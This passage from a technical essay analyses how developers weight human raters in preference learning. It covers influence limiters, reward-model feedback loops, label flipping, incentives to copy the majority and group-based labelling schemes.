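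Each account can do at most $c/n$ net damage, so an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ in total. Raters who want to maximize their influence still do best by rating honestly. In preference learning, the reference signal would replace the target user's rating.

This protection makes the system ignore useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that it discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ information from each honest rater. In 2008 they proved that every algorithm with the same protection must discard at least on that order in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from someone guessing at random. A useful system therefore cannot withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

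A simplified version with squared error shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the others' combined prediction is always 0.5 and a new rater is always certain and right. With an allowance of 0.01, the rater can move the first prediction only to 0.51. That lowers the squared error by almost 0.01, so the amount available for the next comparison nearly doubles. After eight comparisons, the rater can move the prediction to 1. With an allowance of 0.0001, which protects against 100 times as many fake accounts, this takes 15 comparisons.

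The limiter does little to stop rater A. Suppose A reports after B and C, and the allowance is 0.05. The limiter holds the label to 0.37 in round 1 and 0.49 in round 2, but by round 3 A has earned enough credit to push it from 0.20 to 0.65, almost as far as without any limit. A's honest reports reduce the squared error by a total of 0.33, and the lie increases it by 0.38. The net increase is 0.05, exactly the allowance, so the limiter's guarantee holds. A developer might accept this if all comparisons matter equally, but not if A helped with routine questions and did harm on an important one.

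Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate change in a prediction. They leave open how to penalize raters who mislead later predictions, though they consider this a serious threat in recommender systems. The threat also matters in preference learning, where each round's labels train the model that writes the next round's answers.

### Random end dates and caps on share

If raters don't know which round is the last, their weight always has some future value. With a 5% chance of stopping after each round, a rater always expects 19 more rounds. In the formula for the best lie, $V$ then stays roughly constant instead of falling to zero, so the rater has no reason to save a large lie for the end but still gains from small lies in every round.

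For raters who care only about their weight, a random end date works much like discounting later rounds. Frongillo and colleagues' result allows for discounting, and the lottery rules are truthful for each future round separately. But raters usually know when they plan to quit, and the developer can't randomize that. Delaying part of a rater's pay until the developer has scored their final reports gives them a reason to stay honest, unless changing the label is worth more to them than the pay.

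Capping each rater's share limits how far a single lie can move the label. With a cap of 0.3, rater A's lie of 0.8 would move the label by at most 0.24. In the three-round example, the cap would have to be below 0.375 to keep the last label under one half. An equal share among three raters is 0.333, so that cap leaves almost no room to reward accuracy. With 50 raters, a cap of 0.1 still lets the most accurate rater have five times an equal share.

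A cap also weakens the regret guarantee. If one rater is always right and the rest are always confidently wrong, a cap of 0.3 leaves a squared error of 0.49 in every round, no matter how long the project lasts. Raters at the cap get no immediate benefit from further accuracy, so the earlier proofs of truthfulness no longer apply to them. A person who controls three accounts, each with a share of 0.3, has a combined share of 0.9, which the cap was meant to prevent.

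Resnick and Sami contrast their method with a fixed limit of this kind, proposed for voting systems in which creating a fake identity costs something. A fixed limit restricts the harm on every item. The Influence Limiter restricts only the net harm, but it lets informative raters gain influence over time. A developer could combine them, using a fixed cap for the few comparisons where one bad label would do serious harm and earned influence for the rest.

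## Judging raters by a reward model trained on their own labels

Caps and random end dates address raters who misuse their influence. Honest raters can also gain or lose influence for no good reason if the developer scores them against a reward model trained on their own labels.

### How the circle works

1. The developer combines the raters' reports into labels, using the current weights, and trains a reward model on them.
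2. The reward model predicts the winner of each new comparison.
3. The developer uses this prediction as the reference signal and lowers the weights of raters whose reports differ from it.
4. The new weights shape the next round's labels, which train the next reward model.

A rater with a large weight therefore has more influence on the standard that the developer applies to everyone. Dawid–Skene is circular too, but it infers each label from the votes on that comparison alone. A reward model applies what it learned from some comparisons to all the others. In the standard design that Liu and colleagues describe, it turns each prompt and answer into a list of features and scores them with the same parameters in every comparison. If raters prefer longer answers about cooking, the model may also give higher scores to longer answers about medicine.

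The reward model also gives each answer a single score, so it can't record that two groups of raters disagree. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on pooled comparisons acts as a hidden voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. When two groups disagree about a pair, the answer preferred by the group with more total weight gets the higher score.

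The method is tempting because a reward model can score every comparison cheaply and immediately. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has 161,000 training comparisons, so a second human opinion on each would take another 161,000 judgments. Second opinions are also unreliable, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

### Two groups of honest raters

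Suppose one group of raters starts with 60% of the weight and a second group starts with 40%. In each comparison, every rater votes for one answer, and one time in ten they mistakenly vote for the answer they think is worse. The groups agree about which answer is better on three quarters of the comparisons. The remaining quarter pair a long answer with a short one, and the first group prefers the long answer while the second prefers the short one.

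The reward model learns from the weighted labels, so it predicts that the long answer will win. Against that prediction, the larger group is wrong only when it slips, and its mean squared error is 0.1. The smaller group has the same error on the agreed comparisons but 0.9 on the contested ones, so its mean is

$$0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.9=0.3$$

Under Hao and Duan's update with a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the larger group's weight by 0.99 and the smaller group's by 0.97. After $t$ rounds, the smaller group's share is

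$$\frac{0.4\times0.97^t}{0.4\times0.97^t+0.6\times0.99^t}$$

This is about 19% after 50 rounds and 1% after 200. No rater has lied or become more or less careful. The weighted label for the long answer on a contested comparison rises from 0.58 to 0.89 without any new evidence about the answers, although the rise looks like growing confidence.

If the groups only have different tastes, there is no error to correct. But if the long answers in the contested comparisons are padded and users who act on them do worse, the larger group shares an error. Scoring raters against an external reference, such as the recorded outcomes, would then reverse the two groups' losses.

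| Rounds | Smaller group's share, trained model as reference | Label for the long answer | Smaller group's share, external reference | Label for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.58 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 19% | 0.75 | 65% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.84 | 84% | 0.23 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.89 | 98% | 0.12 |

When raters are judged against the external reference, the smaller group's share of the weight rises above half after 20 rounds, and the labels start to favor the short answers. If the same raters cast the same votes but are judged by the reward model trained on their labels, the error grows every round.

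This is only an illustration. It assumes fixed groups, a constant share of contested comparisons and a reward model that always predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it. It also rounds each prediction to a win or a loss. If the developer instead scores votes against the model's probability, which starts at 0.58 on contested comparisons, the two groups' mean losses differ by only 0.03 at first. The smaller group's share still falls, but more slowly, to about 35% after 50 rounds and 14% after 200.

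### Random errors cancel out, but shared errors don't

Judging raters by a model trained on their own labels can work well when their mistakes are random. Suppose some raters are always right and others click at random. The random votes cancel out, so a model trained on all the votes mostly learns from the accurate raters. It will agree with them more often than with the random clickers, even if every comparison has only one vote.

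*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) used this idea to label images. Its method trains a classifier on the raters' labels, estimates each rater's error rates by treating the classifier's predictions as the truth, then retrains the classifier with labels adjusted for those error rates. Trained on 35,000 images with about nine labels each from real raters, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.447 for Dawid–Skene and 0.433 for a majority vote. Training on the correct labels gave 0.512. The method's advantage was much larger in simulations with only one label per image.

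The proof assumes that each item has one true label, that raters are accurate enough on average, and that the method uses fresh data at each stage. The first assumption can fail when raters' preferences differ, and the second can fail when many raters share a bias.

### What happens when developers flip disputed labels

Several studies have tested one step in this circular process, using a reward model's scores to overrule human labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, in different random orders. For about a quarter of the comparisons, the models on average scored the answer the human had rejected higher, even though they had trained on that human's choice.

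They then compared the human labels in a separate validation set with labels from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI:

| Comparisons | Human label agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 500 that the reward models disputed most | 16% |
| Those with almost equal scores | 54% |
| 500 that the reward models disputed least | 96% |

A new reward model trained only on the most disputed fifth of the labels did worse than chance on the validation set. Flipping those labels improved its accuracy. This is good evidence that many disputed labels are mistakes, but GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set. If GPT-4 and the reward models are both biased toward longer answers, they will both count an honest vote for a short answer as wrong. The ten reward models are not independent of each other either, since they all learned from the same labels and can all learn the same bias.

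Some disputes also have no right answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or program the user wants. The answers' scores differ by 0.003 on average. A developer who treats this as a win for one answer will penalize about half the raters for no reason.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also trained a reward model on all the human labels and flipped those that contradicted its scores. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then trained language models on the original and the flipped labels, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' outputs with those of a baseline fine-tuned on example answers but not on comparisons. Flipping raised the win rate against the baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4%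 to 60.2% on TL;DR.

On balance, flipping seems to have helped. But Xu and colleagues then used the flipped labels as the correct answers in the rest of their experiments, so a careful human judgment that conflicted with the reward model would count as wrong in all of them. A developer who scores raters this way would also count that judgment against the rater.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each label is reversed. It bases this estimate on the lengths of the answers and the size of the gap between their scores under the language model being trained. It alternates between updating the estimate and updating the model. Length may well help to identify mistakes, but a rater who honestly prefers short answers could look like one who keeps making mistakes.

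### Why a model has trouble correcting itself

Training a model on its own predictions is called self-training. Its main danger is *confirmation bias*, in which a mistaken prediction becomes a training label and makes the same mistake more likely next time. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this by training a reward model on labels from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then using the reward model's scores to select labels for the next round. The table shows accuracy before and after five rounds, measured against the flipped human labels.

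| Labels added in each round | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels on 4% of the comparisons | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| The same, but with human labels repeated four times and doubtful machine labels dropped | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the reward model barely improved and kept its mistakes, because nothing in the process contradicted them. Adding human labels to the existing pool made almost no difference. The human labels helped only when Xu and colleagues gave them more influence and removed many of the doubtful machine labels. For rater weighting, this suggests that a few outside checks will achieve little if the developer mixes them with many more model-based scores.

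Hosseini and colleagues come closest to testing the full feedback loop, because their method trains a reward model and the raters' weights together. As described earlier, the method had a perfect record with three reliable raters and one who voted the wrong way, but this depended on starting all the reward model's scores at zero. With the same raters and large random starting scores, it found the correct direction in only 36% of runs. It trusted the raters who happened to agree with the random scores, and their votes then reinforced those scores. Starting scores of a more ordinary size caused much less trouble. In online preference learning, though, a developer who continues training the last round's reward model always starts with one that already favors some answers.

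Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten. With scores starting at zero, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and wrong when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee." When they used the method to train simulated robots, it did better than equal weighting, but reliable raters were in the majority in all of those tests. The simulated raters also shared one hidden standard, so the tests didn't include honest groups with different tastes.

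A similar problem appears when the raters are AI models. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulated a network in which small models score larger models' answers. Each evaluator's weight rises when its score is close to the weighted average and falls when it is far away. When four of the five evaluators deliberately lowered their scores, average payments to the larger models fell by 52.2% under this rule and 52.1% under a plain average, so the weights offered no protection.

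Tian and colleagues blame this partly on a feedback loop, since the evaluators help set the average that determines their weights. The rule was also too lenient, because it raises an evaluator's weight whenever its distance from the average is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One evaluator tended to give higher scores to worse answers to factual questions, but its average distance was only 0.21, so the rule would usually have raised its weight.

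No published study appears to have measured the whole feedback loop over many rounds with human raters and a language model. Evidence on its parts shows that reward models can find many careless labels but have trouble correcting their own mistakes, and that joint training can reinforce the model's initial preferences. How quickly the loop would shift weight between real groups of raters is unknown.

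### Leaving out the rater's own labels

An obvious fix is to score each rater with a model that never trained on that rater's labels. This prevents raters from grading themselves. Suppose a rater with weight share $s$ reports $r$, the weighted average of the other reports is $m$, and the reward model reproduces the combined label exactly. The rater's squared error is then

$$\big(r-[s\,r+(1-s)\,m]\big)^2=(1-s)^2(r-m)^2$$

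If a rater reports 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the rater's squared error is 0.32 with 5% of the weight but only 0.09 with 50%. The standard is more lenient for influential raters because their own labels have more effect on it. Leaving out the rater's own label gives an error of 0.36 in both cases.

Leaving a rater's own labels out of the reward model that judges them doesn't remove a bias that the other raters share. Suppose ten raters have equal weights, and on every contested comparison six prefer the long answer and four prefer the short one. Leaving out one of the six gives a five-to-four majority for the long answer, and leaving out one of the four gives six to three. Either way, the model scores the long answer higher, so the four still lose weight. Leaving out all six would produce a model that favors the short answer, but the developer would have to know in advance which group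 was wrong.

Training a separate model for each rater also takes a lot of compute. A developer could instead divide the raters into five groups and train five models, each without one group's labels. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) also uses five models, but each predicts labels only for images it didn't train on. This stops a model from memorizing a rater's answer for the image it is labeling, but the model still learns from that rater's answers to other images.

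In tests on image labels, CROWDLAB generally ranked raters more accurately than Dawid–Skene did. It also sensibly reduces the model's influence when the model is inaccurate. But it measures the model's accuracy against the majority vote, so a model that has learned the majority's bias will seem accurate.

### Freezing the model and protecting small weights

A developer can also keep using an earlier reward model to score raters, so that changes in the raters' weights no longer affect the reference. In the two-group example with rounded predictions, this makes no difference because the first model already favors the long answers. Freezing it produces the same verdicts and the same fall to 19% and then 1%.

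Freezing helps more when the developer scores votes against probabilities. The model's probability then stays at 0.58 on contested comparisons instead of rising, and the smaller group has about 26% of the weight after 200 rounds instead of 14%. But a frozen model becomes outdated as online training changes the answers. Wang and colleagues warn that reward models often do poorly on answers unlike those they were trained on.

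Minimum weights keep a group of raters from losing nearly all its influence. Suppose the smaller group has four raters, each guaranteed 6.25% of the total weight, or 25% together. The label for the long answer can then rise only to 0.70. That label still favors the wrong answer, but the group can regain weight faster if the developer later finds an external reference. It would need 54 rounds to grow from 25% to half the weight, compared with 220 rounds from the 1% it holds after 200 rounds without a minimum.

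The minimum has to apply to each rater's share of the total weight. Every weight shrinks under Hao and Duan's update, so a fixed minimum weight would eventually leave all raters with equal weight. Either kind of minimum also keeps some influence for raters who click at random.

### Bringing in outside labels

Only information that doesn't come from the raters' own labels can show that the larger group is wrong. In Hao and Duan's traffic example, road sensors provide it. For ordinary chatbot answers, the nearest substitutes are expert-labeled test items and audits, in which an expert checks a sample of the comparisons raters have already judged.

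Fixed expert items help only if they include the kinds of comparison that are contested. If they include only comparisons both groups agree on, everyone has an error of 0.1 and the shares stay at 60% and 40%. This protects the smaller group but doesn't correct the larger one. Choosing items by the reward model's confidence, as in the golden-question method described earlier, becomes risky after the circle has run for a while. After 200 rounds in the example, the label is 0.89 on contested comparisons and 0.90 on agreed ones, so confidence no longer separates them. An expert who checks the selected items could catch this. Raters may also learn to recognize a fixed set of items.

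Random audits include new answers as they appear and can find mistakes even where the raters and models all agree. But the developer shouldn't just average the results with the model-based scores. If experts check one comparison in ten and the reward model scores the rest, the smaller group's share after 50 rounds is 23%, compared with 19% without audits. The audits would have to cover more than half of the comparisons to reverse the trend, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues' human labels had little effect when they were simply added to the pool.

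Basing the weights on the audits alone is better. A rater from the larger group has an average error of 0.3 against the external reference, and one from the smaller group has an average error of 0.1. With about 30 audited comparisons per rater, this difference is two standard errors. The developer then updates weights more slowly, because each rater has to accumulate that many audits.

A reward model can still help decide which labels an expert should see. Xu and colleagues used one to find comparisons that GPT-4o had probably labeled wrongly, and had humans label those. With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, while the same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons improved it only slightly. These figures again count the flipped labels as correct. Checking only labels on which the raters and the model disagree also misses the errors they share,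 so a developer would still need some random audits.

An expert can determine whether a medication dosage is right. But if the two groups just prefer different response lengths, the audit replaces the larger group's taste with the expert's.

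## Honest raters who disagree with the majority

When a developer scores raters on questions of taste, careful, honest raters can lose all their influence. Under some schemes, their votes even count in favor of the answers they reject.

### How a careful rater ends up with zero weight

Suppose ten raters vote on pairs of answers. Six share one taste and three share another. Each of these nine picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time, while the tenth rater picks at random. The two tastes conflict on half the comparisons.

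A two-label Dawid–Skene model assumes that every comparison has a single true label. With six raters on one side and three on the other, it infers the labels that the larger group prefers, so each rater's estimated accuracy is close to their rate of agreement with that group. For a minority rater, this is

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$$

If the minority's and majority's tastes conflict on a share $c$ of the comparisons, a minority rater's estimated accuracy is $0.9-0.8c$. When $c$ is one half, the minority rater agrees with the majority half the time, as a coin-tosser does, so both have a log-odds weight of zero. The minority rater's weight turns negative once $c$ passes one half.

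| Rater | Weight if tastes conflict on 25% of comparisons | On 50% | On 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six majority raters | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Each of the three minority raters | 0.85 | 0 | −0.66 |
| The coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, so the conflicts fall equally on both labels.

Negative weights can make the model favor the answer that most raters rejected. Suppose the majority's and minority's tastes conflict on 70% of comparisons. On the next comparison, the six majority raters split three to three and the four minority raters all choose the second answer. Seven of the ten raters chose the second answer, but the model gives the first answer an 88% chance of being better because it treats each minority vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

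If someone repeated the questions, the minority raters would mostly give the same answers and the coin-tosser wouldn't. This difference doesn't affect their weights because the model compares raters only with the inferred labels. Huang and colleagues, who apply Dawid–Skene to preference data, say they intend the hidden label only as a way to combine conflicting votes into one signal, not as an objectively correct answer. The minority raters get the same weight under either interpretation because the calculation doesn't change.

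Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, found the same pattern with a different method, which estimates weights from how raters' votes vary together. In their simulation, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. The weights split at roughly zero, with the majority's above and the minority's below. After more training the robot could do both, so the two groups stopped disagreeing and their weights no longer differed. A minority rater's weight can therefore change just because the model starts producing different answers.

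### The incentive to copy the majority

A minority rater who understands the scheme can regain weight by voting as the majority would. Suppose one of the three raters above agrees with the inferred labels on 10 of the first 20 comparisons, then copies the majority and agrees on 18 of the next 20. The rater's estimated accuracy rises to 28/40, or 0.7, and their weight rises from 0 to 0.85.

A rater with a negative weight has two reasons to vote dishonestly. Voting for the answer they dislike pushes the label toward the one they prefer, and it improves their record because it matches the majority. Once their weight turns positive, voting with the majority still raises it but pushes the label toward the answer they dislike.

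Hao and Duan's update never produces negative weights, but it rewards the same behavior if the reference signal is the majority's verdict. With one comparison per round and a step size of 0.1, an honest rater who disagrees with the verdict half the time has an expected weight of 0.08 after 50 rounds. A rater who correctly predicts the verdict nine times in ten has an expected weight of 0.61.

The update is still truthful in the sense of Hao and Duan's theorem, which treats a rater's preference and the rater's forecast of the reference signal as the same number. Hao and Duan also mention ratings of ChatGPT and Gemini as feedback that mobile services collect. For many of those ratings, the preference and the forecast can differ, and a rule that elicits truthful forecasts can suppress true preferences.

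Copying the majority also removes evidence of disagreement. With equal weights and honest votes, the average label for the majority's answer on a contested comparison is 0.62. If the three minority raters vote honestly and lose their weight, the label rises to 0.90, but the records still show that they consistently disagreed, so the developer can restore their influence later. If they copy the majority, the label is 0.86 even with equal weights, and nothing in the data shows that they ever disagreed.

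### Removing raters who contradict themselves

A developer could instead filter out raters whose own ratings are inconsistent, whether or not they agree with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in the study that reported changed harm verdicts for 18.6% of prompts. They used the datasets PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

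Raters in both PRISM and PluriHarms often contradicted themselves. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs, compared with 37% in PluriHarms.

The filter used only PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

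$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 suggests the rater has a settled view of the theme. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as "harmful".

The verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, compared with drawing from all the raters. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to combine these counts, which add up to 28 out of about 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent half alone would then change about 11% of verdicts. Using a random half of the raters would probably also change some verdicts near the cutoff, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

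The ratio doesn't depend on agreement with other raters, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view passes the filter. But the filter still favored raters who saw more harm. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a link between unstable judgment and leniency.

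Another explanation is the formula itself, which gives a high variance to a rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme and a low variance to one who rates the whole theme as very harmful. The filter may therefore remove some careful, lenient raters along with careless ones. It didn't seem to remove particular demographic groups disproportionately, since race, gender, age, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. No one has tested whether the filter leads to a better reward model.

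### Group differences in reliability scores

If members of some groups disagree with the majority more often, a score that rewards agreement will give those groups less influence. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for such differences among 1,481 people who had judged whether texts were positive or negative. They measured each person's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

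White raters' agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 and Black raters' averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Conservatives, moderates and liberals averaged 0.40, 0.42 and 0.38, which could be chance, and men and women didn't differ significantly. The racial gap is only about a fifth of the standard deviation among individuals. Nearly a third of raters had very low agreement with the majority, so an agreement score would mostly penalize individuals across all groups, and Black raters somewhat more often.

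In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters from different racial and age groups each judged whether the same 350 chatbot conversations were safe. When agreement was measured as the share of a group who chose its most popular response, white raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did, and multiracial raters significantly less. By another measure, Latine raters agreed the most. A scheme that compared people only with members of their own group could therefore still give some groups lower scores.

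Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, using signs such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation. Neither sign depends on whether a rater disagreed with others. *GRASP* (2023), a later analysis of group disagreement, used ratings from the 104 who remained. If the earlier screening had relied on agreement, it would have removed some of the disagreement that *GRASP* was meant to study.

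Fleisig and colleagues used the same dataset to test filters that do depend on raters' answers. One was MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene that estimates how often each rater ignores the question. Another was CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others and allows for ambiguous items. CrowdTruth narrowed the range of opinion fastest. Simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer scored higher on agreement than many honest dissenters would. Fleisig and colleagues found it best to remove fewer than 5% of raters this way, because removing more moves the average rating away from that of the genuine raters.

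Some disagreement can be predicted from raters' demographics, which suggests that it isn't just noise. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) trained a model to predict individual raters' scores for text that may target people by race, religion or gender. Its average error was 0.87 when given only the text and 0.77 when also given the raters' demographics. Identifying the rater behind each score didn't help (0.88), perhaps because each person had labeled only about 20 examples. A developer with few votes from each rater may therefore learn more about a rater's views from their demographic group than from their past votes.

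None of these studies reports Dawid–Skene weights by group for comparisons of chatbot answers. They show that agreement varies between groups on related tasks, but not how large the difference in weight would be.

### When dissent is a mistake

On factual questions, weighting can help both when a dissenter is wrong and when the majority is. Suppose a pharmacist is right about dosages 95% of the time and nine other raters are right 60% of the time. If the developer has learned these figures from verified answers, the pharmacist's log-odds weight is 2.94 and each of the others has 0.41. The pharmacist and one other rater can then outvote the other eight. Weighting all ten equally would protect dissent in general, but it would reduce accuracy. If the raters err independently and a coin toss settles ties, an equal vote is right about 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the weighted vote.

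Chhan and colleagues tested weighting on simulated raters who shared one goal but made mistakes at different rates, mostly between 15% and 40%. Weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage grew as the raters' error rates became more unequal.

A gap between groups can also reflect real differences in accuracy. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 459 people answered reading-comprehension questions, a largely objective task, and accuracy still varied with their backgrounds. For example, people with graduate degrees did better. The study also examined 50 questions on which the raters' combined answer didn't fully match the reference answer. At least one rater had answered each of them correctly.

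A group's lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that a weighting scheme is suppressing the group's values. The developer also needs to know whether the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asked. Coyne makes the same point about the role of raters by distinguishing evidence from authority.

### Repeating questions

A developer can tell the minority raters in the example from the coin-tosser by asking each rater the same question twice. A minority rater gives the same vote both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while the coin-tosser does so with probability 0.5. If the developer repeats 20 comparisons and requires the two votes to match on at least 15, 86% of minority raters pass and only 2% of coin-tossers do.

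Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, until each rater has 15 to 20 repeats. This is fairly cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest rewording some questions to find out whether raters respond to the wording or the meaning. Doing both adds 15–25% to the project's cost.

Checking raters' consistency by repeating questions gives a minority rater no reason to copy the majority, but it still rewards other kinds of misreporting. Someone who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading anything. Swapping the order of the two answers catches people who always vote for the first one, but not those who go by length. The test works best as a pass-or-fail screen, because if higher consistency earned more weight, raters would have a reason to follow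 a simple rule even on close comparisons that deserve thought.

### Separate weights for each topic

Suppose the agreed comparisons in the ten-rater example are all about facts and the contested ones are all about style. The table compares how the minority raters would fare under several schemes.

| Scheme | Minority rater's weight on facts | On style | Coin-tosser's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
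| Separate weights by topic | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Separate weights, with a minimum of zero | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate true label for each group | 2.20 | 2.20, toward their own group's label | 0 |

Separate weights for each topic restore the minority raters' influence on facts but leave them much worse off on style. Their accuracy on style appears to be 0.1, so the model counts each of their style votes as almost a full vote for the opposite choice. A developer who weights by topic should therefore use accuracy only for questions with correct answers, and weight everyone equally on matters of taste.

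Estimating a separate weight for each topic takes longer. With five equally common topics, a rater needs five times as many comparisons for each weight to be as precise as a single overall weight. Topic weights do make one kind of misreporting harder, because a rater can't gain influence by answering accurately about traffic and then use it on politics. If the developer still scores votes on style by whether they match the majority, raters in the minority have as much reason as before to copy the majority.

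### Minimum weights

A minimum weight of zero prevents the model from reversing anyone's votes, but it also discards the information in a saboteur's votes, which the model could use if negative weights were allowed. A minimum above zero also keeps some of the minority's influence, which slows the self-reinforcing loss of weight described earlier.

Raters whose weight is already at the minimum can't lose any more of it, so a weighting scheme gives them little reason to be honest. With a minimum share of 5%, a report that is off by 0.8 moves the label by only 0.04. That is tolerable from one person, but someone with ten accounts at the minimum controls half the label.

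### A true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the single true label with one for each group of raters. Its model assumes that a rater gives their group's true label with some probability, called competence, and otherwise answers without regard to that label. It estimates the labels and competences together. In the ten-rater example, the three minority raters would agree with their group's label nine times in ten and look as reliable as the majority.

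Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five votes on each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed more often, Dawid–Skene, MACE and the other standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

Representing small groups this way takes many votes per item. With five votes per item, a group that makes up 30% of the raters has no vote on about 17% of the items, and a 10% group has no vote on about 59%. In another simulation, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the labels of a 30% group with five votes per item, but needed more than 15 to do as well for a 10% group. Recruiting more people from the small group costs less than collecting more votes from everyone. The method doesn't help a lone minority rater, because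 there is nobody to compare them with.

On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each demographic group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on other labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think that opinions about offensiveness varied more between individuals than between the groups. The method requires the developer to collect personal information about raters or infer the groups from their votes.

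Chhan and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 40 of them in a minority, sorted them into two clusters by weight, and then combined the votes within each cluster. The resulting labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. But every simulated rater voted on every comparison, and few real projects collect that much data.

Inferring groups from votes also lets people who coordinate pass as a minority. The inventors of the weighting method that Chhan and colleagues used also studied *cartels*, small groups that try to steer the result away from the truth, and proved that the weights can reveal them. Chhan and colleagues use the same pattern to find minorities worth listening to. If four people consistently disagree with everyone else, their votes alone can't show whether they share an unusual taste or are coordinating. Groups based on stated demographics can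 be abused too, since people can claim to belong to whichever group gives them more influence.

### Weighting within groups before combining them

Separate labels for each group still leave open what to train a single model on. One answer is to fix each group's share of the final label in advance and use raters' records only to divide that share among its members:

$$\text{label}=\sum_g s_g\times(\text{weighted average of the reports in group } g)$$

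Here $s_g$ is the share of group $g$, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the groups of six and three have shares of two thirds and one third. If the majority raters report 0.9 for an answer and the minority raters report 0.1, the label is 0.63 no matter how many rounds the project lasts. A careless rater loses influence only to other members of the same group. But if the developer rounds labels to a win or a loss, the minority still loses every contested comparison.

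Choosing the shares means deciding how much each group's views should count, and accuracy records cannot settle that. The choice also affects the incentive to lie about group membership. If both groups had a share of one half, each minority rater would have twice the influence of a majority rater, so majority raters would have a reason to claim they belong to the minority.

If the developer scores raters against their own group's average, they still face pressure to conform within each group. Someone with an unusual view in the smaller group has the same reason to hide it as the minority raters had at the start. The members of a group can also exaggerate together without losing weight, because they still agree with each other. If all three minority raters report 0 instead of 0.1, the label falls from 0.63 to 0.60.

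## How systems in use screen and weight raters

The systems with published rules are much simpler than the schemes described so far. They mostly decide whether to include each rater, then weight all included raters equally.

### Screening at AI laboratories

Two papers from 2022 took opposite approaches to screening. Coyne recounts that for its paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. It also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts and asked them how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups.

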